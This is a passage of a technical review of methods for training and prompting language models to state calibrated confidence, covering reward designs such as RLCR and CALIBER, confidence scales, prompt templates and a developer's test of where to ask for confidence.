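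On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, a 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.03 after RLCR, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50. After answering, the RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward lowered ECE much more than the analysis did. Skipping the analysis raised ECE only to 0.09, while adding it to the model trained on correctness alone lowered ECE only to 0.34.

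### One attempt or many

These methods sample several responses to each question, so training can compare a stated confidence with either of two targets. One is whether this attempt was right, $c_i$. The other is the success rate over all $N$ attempts:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

If the model answers a film question correctly in 7 of 10 attempts, the success-rate target is 0.7 for all ten. The single-attempt target is 1 for the seven correct attempts and 0 for the three incorrect ones.

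Finlay and colleagues argue that pre-answer confidence should be trained on the success rate and post-answer confidence on the single attempt. Using the wrong target is more serious after the answer than before it. Before the reasoning, both targets have the same optimum, because average squared error is lowest at the true probability of success, but the single-attempt target is noisier. At $p = 0.7$, its standard deviation is 0.46, compared with 0.08 for the average of 32 attempts. After the answer, the success rate is the wrong target even on average. If the success rate is 70%, it rewards 70% confidence even in an attempt that contains "10:40 to 11:15 is 75 minutes", an error the model could notice.

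Not every method follows this rule. COREA, from *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses the success rate as the target for confidence stated after the answer. DCPO, from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), mixes the two targets. With equal weights, the target for a wrong attempt at the film question would be 0.35, so even a model that recognized every error would learn to state 35% confidence in its wrong answers to that question.

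### CALIBER

CALIBER, the method that Finlay and colleagues propose, puts two confidences in one response. The model writes a pre-answer confidence, its reasoning, its answer and a post-answer confidence, each between its own labels. The reward for response $i$ is

$$R_i = c_i + f_i + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{pre},i}-\hat p)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{post},i}-c_i)^2\bigr]$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the response follows the format. Responses that don't follow it earn nothing.

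Training took 500 steps on mathematics problems with numerical answers. A warm-up stage rewarded only the format and the pre-answer confidence. It lasted 400 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 for a 30-billion-parameter one. The remaining steps used the full reward.

The warm-up was necessary because training compares each response with the others to the same question. Suppose all 32 responses state 90% confidence before answering a problem that the model solves half the time. Each receives the same 0.16 penalty, so comparing them doesn't teach the model to correct its pre-answer confidence. The other rewards vary much more between responses and dominate the training. Without the warm-up, the pre-answer confidences collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered.

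Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with RLCR and with simplified versions of three other methods, marked "lite". CALIBER's scores below are for its post-answer confidence.

| Method | Position and target | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 7B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC | 30B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | after, this attempt | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| COREA-lite | after, success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 79.3% | 0.039 | 0.787 | 82.7% |
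| DCPO-lite | after, a mix of both | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7% |
| CoCA-lite | before, success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| CALIBER | both, matched | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

CALIBER was clearly better calibrated in the 7B model. In the 30B model it was about level with RLCR and DCPO-lite, which had slightly higher AUROCs. The in-domain figures are probably slightly too favorable for every method, because the researchers used the same 1,000 test problems to choose which training checkpoint to report.

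As the 7B model worked, its average confidence rose from 78.5% to 83.5% for right answers and fell from 62.6% to 54.5% for wrong ones. In one problem, one person has the flu, 196 people have it after two rounds of infection, and the model must find how many people each person infects per round. The answer is 13, because (1 + 13)² = 196. The model set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5, guessed 14, and lowered its confidence from 80% to 30%.

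The 30B model's pre-answer confidence was much less useful. It averaged 93.6% on problems the model got right and 91.2% on those it got wrong. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, the model answered only 5% correctly, but its pre-answer confidence averaged about 88% whether it was right or wrong, so the ECE there must have been at least 0.82. The good 30B results therefore come entirely from the post-answer confidence.

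### What the simplified baselines leave out

The 30B CoCA-lite model, mentioned earlier, has a low ECE (0.023) but almost no discrimination (AUROC 0.508). Finlay and colleagues attribute this to its nearly constant confidence.

Training could still produce useful pre-answer confidence despite this result. CoCA-lite had no warm-up and applied one combined reward to the whole response. The original CoCA, by Li and colleagues, calculates separate rewards for the confidence and the answer, and uses each to update only the corresponding tokens. It also scales the confidence reward by how much it varies between responses, so small differences still count.

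Li and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. The AUROC of their pre-answer confidence was 0.71 to 0.88 on mathematics and 0.67 to 0.73 on programming and factual questions. In a further experiment with the 7B model, they compared separate rewards with a combined one:

| AUROC | Separate rewards | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.66 | 0.50 |
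| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Programming, average | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Factual questions, average | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The paper's average for mathematics is 0.73 with separate rewards and 0.74 with a combined reward, so it doesn't show this loss. The average gives equal weight to two competition sets of 30 problems each, and the model with separate rewards solved only one problem in one of those sets. CoCA-lite's near-chance AUROC may therefore come largely from the combined reward.

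The same experiment compared CoCA with RLCR, which states confidence after the answer. RLCR had the higher AUROC on MATH-500 (0.91 against 0.86), but the two tied on GSM8K and CoCA was slightly ahead on programming and factual questions. CoCA gave its confidence after about 10 tokens, while RLCR needed about 840 on mathematics. With suitable training, waiting until after the answer to state confidence seems to improve AUROC only modestly.

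The other simplifications may matter too. COREA-lite uses squared error, but Zhang and colleagues recommend absolute error for COREA because squared error raised ECE from 0.12 to 0.31 in their tests, which they suspect was due to unstable training. DCPO-lite drops the separate updates for confidence and answer tokens. When Ma and colleagues removed these from DCPO, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%. CALIBER might also improve with separate updates, so the comparison is a better test of the choice of positions and targets than of the published methods.

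### Swapping the targets

To test whether the match between position and target matters, Finlay and colleagues trained a version of CALIBER with the targets swapped. They trained its pre-answer confidence to predict whether the single attempt was correct, and its post-answer confidence to predict the success rate. The table gives the ECE of the post-answer confidence.

| Test questions | 7B matched | 7B swapped | 30B matched | 30B swapped |
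|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (as in training) | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

In the 7B model, swapping slightly improved ECE on mathematics, although AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.790. The matched targets had the lower ECE on all three unfamiliar sets.

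The experiment has some weaknesses. The swapped run used 400 steps for its first stage and 100 for its second. This matches CALIBER's schedule for the 7B model but not for the 30B model, where the differences are larger on every set except SimpleQA. The swapped run's first stage also rewarded correct answers, while CALIBER's did not. Because both targets changed together, the results don't show which mismatch caused the harm.

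COREA-lite also complicates the argument, because it trains post-answer confidence on the supposedly wrong target yet had the highest AUROC of any method in five of the six tests on unfamiliar questions. This may be because these sets mix easy and hard questions, so a model can get a high AUROC just by recognizing the hard ones. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question would better test whether post-answer confidence reflects the particular answer.

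### Supervised training of the confidence token

Confidence can also be trained without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let a model answer, add "Confidence:", and read the probabilities $q_0$ to $q_{100}$ that it gives to the numbers from 0 to 100 as its next token. Training then minimizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(c - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

If the answer is wrong and the model assigns probability 0.5 each to "90" and "10", the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41. Moving all the probability to "10" reduces the loss to 0.01. Over many answers that are each right with probability 0.67, the loss is lowest when the model always writes "67".

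ConfTuner needed only 2,000 HotpotQA questions for training, with one answer each. Across five question sets, four of them unlike the training data, average AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.62 to 0.69 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.52 to 0.68 in Ministral-8B. Calibration improved less evenly, and Qwen's ECE was still 0.42 on HotpotQA, the training dataset.

The researchers also trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings were somewhat more accurate than GPT-4o's own (AUROC 0.63 against 0.59). This training therefore at least partly teaches a model to judge an answer from its text, which doesn't require access to the computation that produced it.

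### A warning during the reasoning

A confidence number at the end of a response comes too late to change the answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares this number with a marker that the model writes in its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact.

Their reward for the final number works out to the same formula as RLCR's. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell to 0.166. Stating 36% confidence for every answer would have given 0.230, so the stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

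With the warning marker, a right answer scored 3.5 points and a wrong answer scored 0. Without it, a right answer scored 5 and a wrong answer lost 2. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected score is $3.5p$ with the marker and $7p - 2$ without it. The marker raises the expected score when $p$ is below 4/7, so using it amounts to stating that the chance of success is under about 57%.

After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from better formatting, because the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to nearly 100%.

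The first marker could appear anywhere in the response, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that the model signals doubt while it is still reasoning. But the reward depended only on the final answer and the presence of markers, so it didn't encourage the model to put a marker at the step that went wrong. The main results don't test whether the model did so.

Guo and colleagues also used both signals to decide when to search for evidence. Using the final number, the model searched on 48.1% of questions and got 41.6% exact matches; using the marker, it searched on 61.4% and got 40.9%. In this test the model always finished an answer before searching and then answered again, so it couldn't benefit from the marker's main advantage, its early position. A fairer test would pause the reasoning at the marker, search, and continue from there.

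Training the final number barely changed the structure of the hidden states at that position, while training the marker changed them increasingly in the later layers. This fits the evidence that models already encode an evaluation of a finished answer, which training only has to connect to the right number.

### Accuracy and new tasks

Training a model to state its confidence usually lowers its accuracy only slightly. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR scored 62.1% on HotpotQA and 72.7% on mathematics, compared with 63.0% and 72.9% for training on correctness alone. CALIBER's accuracy was lower than that of correctness-only training by 0.9 points in the 7B model and 1.6 points in the 30B model. The drop can be larger on hard problems. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR scored 32.8% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 40.0% for correctness-only training and 41.6% for DCPO.

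Combining rewards for correctness and confidence could cause such losses when every attempt at a problem is wrong. A reward for correctness alone gives all these attempts the same score, but RLCR's reward scores the least confident one highest, which reinforces its faulty reasoning along with its lower confidence. Using separate updates for correctness and confidence avoids this.

Calibration carries over only partly to new tasks. A model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21 on six other question sets, much better than the 0.46 from correctness-only training but much worse than its own 0.03 on HotpotQA. Discrimination can carry over better. The 30B CALIBER model, trained only on mathematics, had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA (0.857) than on mathematics (0.797), though its ECE was five times as high on TriviaQA as on mathematics.

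## Designing the question and the output format

Most developers can't retrain the model they use, but they can choose when to ask for a confidence score, how to word the question and how to use the score. The best choices depend on the decision the score will inform.

### Matching the position to the decision

| Decision | Where to ask | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Send the question to a cheap or an expensive model | End of the question | Fair for probes on open-weight models, weak for stated confidence |
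| Stop the reasoning early | Inside the trace, with a probe | Good on recall questions, mixed on hard problems |
| Accept or reject an answer | After the answer, possibly in a new conversation | Consistent in direction, but the gain is often small |
| Check whether the model followed its instructions | After the answer, with the trace still available | Plausible, but untested |

A router has to estimate whether a model will succeed before the model starts working on the problem, when the available signal is weaker. With an open-weight model, a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong will usually predict success better than asking the model how confident it is. Developers who use a closed model have only its stated confidence, and they should check that it varies with success, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's pre-answer confidence on mathematics did not.

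A few forced answers that agree are not enough to justify stopping early, and a system that does stop early should let the model write its answer in its usual way.

Asking for a confidence estimate both before and after the answer makes sense when there are two decisions, such as choosing a model and then deciding whether to show its answer. The two estimates measure different things, so their average has no clear meaning. Separate calls are safer than one response with two confidence fields, because a "90%" at the top would be in the model's context when it later rates its answer, and a model not trained to give both estimates might just repeat the first. Kale avoided this by recording the first estimate and then giving the model the problem afresh. Finlay and colleagues put both estimates in one response, but they trained their models to do so.

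### Three templates and their costs

The first template asks for a pre-answer estimate and shortens the prompt that Kale used:

> Do not solve the problem below. Estimate the probability that you would answer it correctly if you tried. Write only "Confidence: X%", where X is a whole number from 0 to 100.
>
> Problem: [problem]

The main risk is that the model gives nearly the same number for every problem. A reasoning model may also solve the problem in its hidden reasoning before it writes the number, which defeats the purpose and takes as much compute as answering.

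The second template puts the reasoning first, then the answer, then the confidence:

> Solve the problem below. Write your reasoning first. Then write "Answer:" followed by the answer alone. On the next line, write "Confidence: X%", where X is the probability that this answer is correct.
>
> Problem: [problem]

This method uses the least compute to get a confidence estimate after the answer. But the model may be biased toward the answer it has just written, and the extra instruction may change the answer.

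The third template is a separate evaluation call in a new conversation:

> Below are a question and a proposed answer. Estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Write only "Confidence: X%", where X is a whole number from 0 to 100.
>
> Question: [question]
>
> Proposed answer: [answer]

The question avoids the phrase "your answer", as did the prompts in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that presented an answer as the user's. The evaluator's prompt omits any doubts expressed in the trace unless the developer includes the trace.

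Suppose the problem takes 100 tokens, the instructions 40, the reasoning 790, the answer 10, and the confidence 5. These numbers are invented.

| Template | Tokens the model reads | Tokens the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-answer estimate | 140 | 5 |
| Reasoning, answer, confidence | 140 | 805 |
| Separate evaluation of the answer alone | 150 extra | 5 extra |
| Separate evaluation of the answer and trace | 940 extra | 5 extra |

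The 2.3- to 2.5-fold cost that Kale found for post-answer confidence matters for a router, which may not use this model's answer. A developer who needs the answer anyway pays extra only for the last few tokens or for one more short call. But a reasoning model may reason again during the evaluation call, which can then cost as much as a second answer.

### Which scale to use

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 mostly give a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Three values accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right.

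Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which lowered ECE in all six models and left accuracy about the same. Most of that reduction may come from how they drew the bins. On MMLU, with ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 on the longer scale to 0.054 on the shorter one. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. LLaMA-4-Maverick's ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.078 to 0.075 with equal numbers of answers in each.

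Their measure of discrimination also improved in every model, but it divides confidence into high and low at 90% or 95%, and changing the scale can move the value a model gives most often across that cutoff. Comparing AUROCs would avoid this. The 0–20 scale is harmless and may help a little. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made discrimination worse in all six models, so it is a bad idea.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in numbers. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, the reward that combines correctness and calibration, using a different confidence format each time.

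| Format | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.177 | 0.736 | 0.241 | 0.642 |
| 0 to 9 | 0.147 | 0.790 | 0.263 | 0.670 |
| Probability | 0.141 | 0.818 | 0.328 | 0.687 |

Probabilities gave the best AUROC on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, but the worst ECE on the unfamiliar ones. The probability format is still the better choice, because a developer can reduce the ECE later. R1-Distill-Qwen showed the same trade-off without this training when it gave a plain number instead of choosing from ten verbal levels.

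Numeric confidence ratings can fail completely in a particular model. Kumaran found that Gemma 4 31B stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers to one set of multiple-choice questions, while its ratings on ten verbal classes still varied. Across four non-reasoning models, the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.65 with verbal classes and 0.51 to 0.68 with numbers. Token probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80, so they are a better choice than either format for direct multiple-choice answers, if the developer can get them.

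### Wording and several candidates

Small changes in wording usually have small effects. *I-CALM* (2026) tried four paraphrases of a prompt on GPT-4o mini and concluded that wording did not strongly affect the model's stated confidence. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated 100 queries under two wordings, and the ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Even with a high correlation, one wording could produce consistently higher ratings, which would matter to a system with a fixed threshold.

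*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was less stable under changes to the confidence question, including its scale, than under changes to the rest of the prompt (robustness scores of 0.913 and 0.986, respectively). Developers should therefore keep one wording and reset the threshold whenever they change it.

Examples in the prompt may also lead a model to state particular numbers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt in which 25 was defined as a random guess among four options. On questions the models could not know the answer to, they tended to state 25% even when they guessed right more often than that, possibly because the prompt had given them the number.

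Another option is to ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, such as 80% for 95 minutes, 15% for 75 and 5% for 155. The evidence for this is mixed. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews earlier work in which asking GPT-4 for four candidates lowered expected calibration error on two question sets but raised it on TriviaQA. In other work, the candidates' probabilities often added up to more than 100%.

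In Jhang's own experiment, models gave five possible probabilities for a single statement, each with a weight, and the answer was their weighted average. With only three values, for example, weights of 0.5 on 60%, 0.3 on 80% and 0.2 on 90% would average 72%. Compared with asking for one number, this reduced the share of extreme values by 7 to 39 percentage points across 15 model set-ups. In most of them, the average also moved less when the model received new evidence. The statements had no known true probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the less extreme numbers were more accurate.

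### Small models that are always nearly certain

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions each. On average, 91.7% of their confidence reports were 95% or higher, and rescaling can't fix this clustering.

Cacioli recommends screening a model's confidence reports before using them. The screen rejects a model that uses fewer than three different confidence values, or that puts more than 95% of its reports on the same side of 50%. All seven models failed the full screen. The check is quick and useful as a warning, but it can reject a good signal. Model B from the scoring example, which used only 90% and 70%, would fail both tests despite its AUROC of 1.

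Results were worse with ten verbal classes, where five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 59% to 76% for models on the numeric scale. The prompt was probably at fault, because its instructions were to classify "the answer above" before there was an answer, and they never included answering the question. Similar wording worked for Kumaran and colleagues because they showed the model a finished answer. A prompt written for a separate evaluation call can therefore fail badly when a developer moves it into the call that generates the answer.

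A second preregistered study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), shows that a model whose stated confidence is saturated may still have useful information. On 1,000 trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B was right 57.2% of the time but reported near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time.

| Signal from Gemma 3 4B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 |
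| Probe at the answer's last token, last layer | 0.805 |
| Stated confidence after the planned training | 0.509 |
| Stated confidence after a second, unplanned training run | 0.774 |

The training targets came from ten attempts at each question. A question the model got right all ten times had a target of 95%, and one it never got right had a target of 5%. The planned version kept only questions where the most common answer was right. This removed nearly all the low targets, so the model learned to keep stating high confidence.

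The second run used all the questions. Afterwards the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. The answers it rated 5% were right 22% of the time, and those it rated 95% were right 77% of the time. That is good enough for an accept-or-reject flag, but accuracy fell to 49.7%, and the result needs replication because Cacioli did not plan this run in advance.

The study also gives an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples per question, but this signal is the number of samples that were correct, so computing it requires the answer key. A deployed system can only measure whether the samples agree. For an untrained model like this one, reading token probabilities or a probe is better than asking the model.

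### Stated confidence in stronger models

ConfidenceBench tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private four-option questions about spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk on a certain day. The models wrote the answer first and then a probability. The last column below gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its own average accuracy every time.

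| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Claude's confidence improved its score about twice as much over what its average accuracy alone would give. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, gained more than any model in the table. Flash-Lite would have done better by always stating 55% confidence. Some of the better models' gain probably comes from recognizing the unknowable questions, which is easier than spotting an error in an ordinary answer.

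Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models in September 2026 on 41 financial questions, asking each question three times. The models searched a folder of documents and returned an answer, a confidence and a list of evidence files. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers and averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was more useful. The model was right on 95% of the answers it rated 90% or higher, and on 65% of those it rated between 80% and 89%.

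The exact gaps are uncertain because the grading program rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". When the six models searched a folder that included irrelevant documents, 72% of all their answers graded wrong had a confidence of 80% or more. That share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. A developer who sees overconfidence should check for grading errors before attributing it to the model.

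### A test of position

The following test compares positions on the developer's own questions, because results from other models and tasks can't show which position works best in a particular product.

1. Choose questions with known answers, and label each one easy or hard from the model's success rate in separate attempts.
2. Generate one response per question with a prompt that doesn't mention confidence, and save it.
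3. Make copies that end at fixed positions, such as the end of the question, halfway through the trace, the end of the trace and the end of the answer. Add a new conversation that shows only the question and answer.
4. Add the same confidence request to every copy, allow no further reasoning, and score each reply against the saved answer. Before the answer, the request should refer to the answer the model will eventually give.
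5. Compute ECE, Brier score and AUROC at each position, for all questions and for easy and hard ones separately.

Asking for the model's confidence can't change the answer, because the request comes after the saved text. With closed models, developers usually can't cut the private reasoning trace partway through, so they can test only at the end of the question, after the finished answer and in a new conversation. Comparing the model's confidence at the end of the question with its success rate over several attempts is also useful.

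The comparison should be paired. A program draws questions at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between two positions, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences forms a 95% confidence interval for the true difference. If each question has several responses, the program should draw whole questions with all their responses, because responses to the same question are not independent.

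Missing replies need a scoring rule chosen in advance. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

The saved copies can't show whether the final product's prompt affects accuracy. Testing that requires running the same questions again, with and without the confidence instruction, and counting the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Repeating the run without the instruction shows how many answers change by chance.

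### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the test has 100 easy questions, of which the model gets 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 50 right. Before answering, the model states 90% on every easy question and 50% on every hard one. After answering, it states only 98% or 80%:

| Stated after the answer | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
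| 98% | 88 | 3 | 47 | 12 | 90% |
| 80% | 2 | 7 | 3 | 38 | 10% |

The developer also has a separate set of marked questions, where answers with a stated confidence of 98% were right 88% of the time and those with 80% were right 14% of the time. Recalibration replaces 98% with 88% and 80% with 14%.

| | Before the answer | After the answer | After, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.235 | 0.025 |
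| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.091 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, easy questions | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUROC, hard questions | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ECE, easy questions | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ECE, hard questions | 0 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The later confidence picks out most of the individual errors. The earlier confidence only separates easy questions from hard ones, and is no better than chance within each group. The developer would still choose the earlier position if they compared only ECE or the Brier score. The later confidence has an ECE of 0.75 × |0.90 − 0.98| + 0.25 × |0.10 − 0.80| = 0.235, but recalibration removes nearly all of it without changing AUROC.

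The separate results also show that the model is still underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones after recalibration, so a product that receives mostly hard questions would need its own correction.

If the product accepts only answers with a confidence above 60%, the pre-answer estimate lets through the 100 easy questions, 90 of which the model answers correctly. The recalibrated post-answer confidence lets through 150 questions, 135 of which the model answers correctly. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, but using the post-answer confidence lets the product answer 50% more questions.
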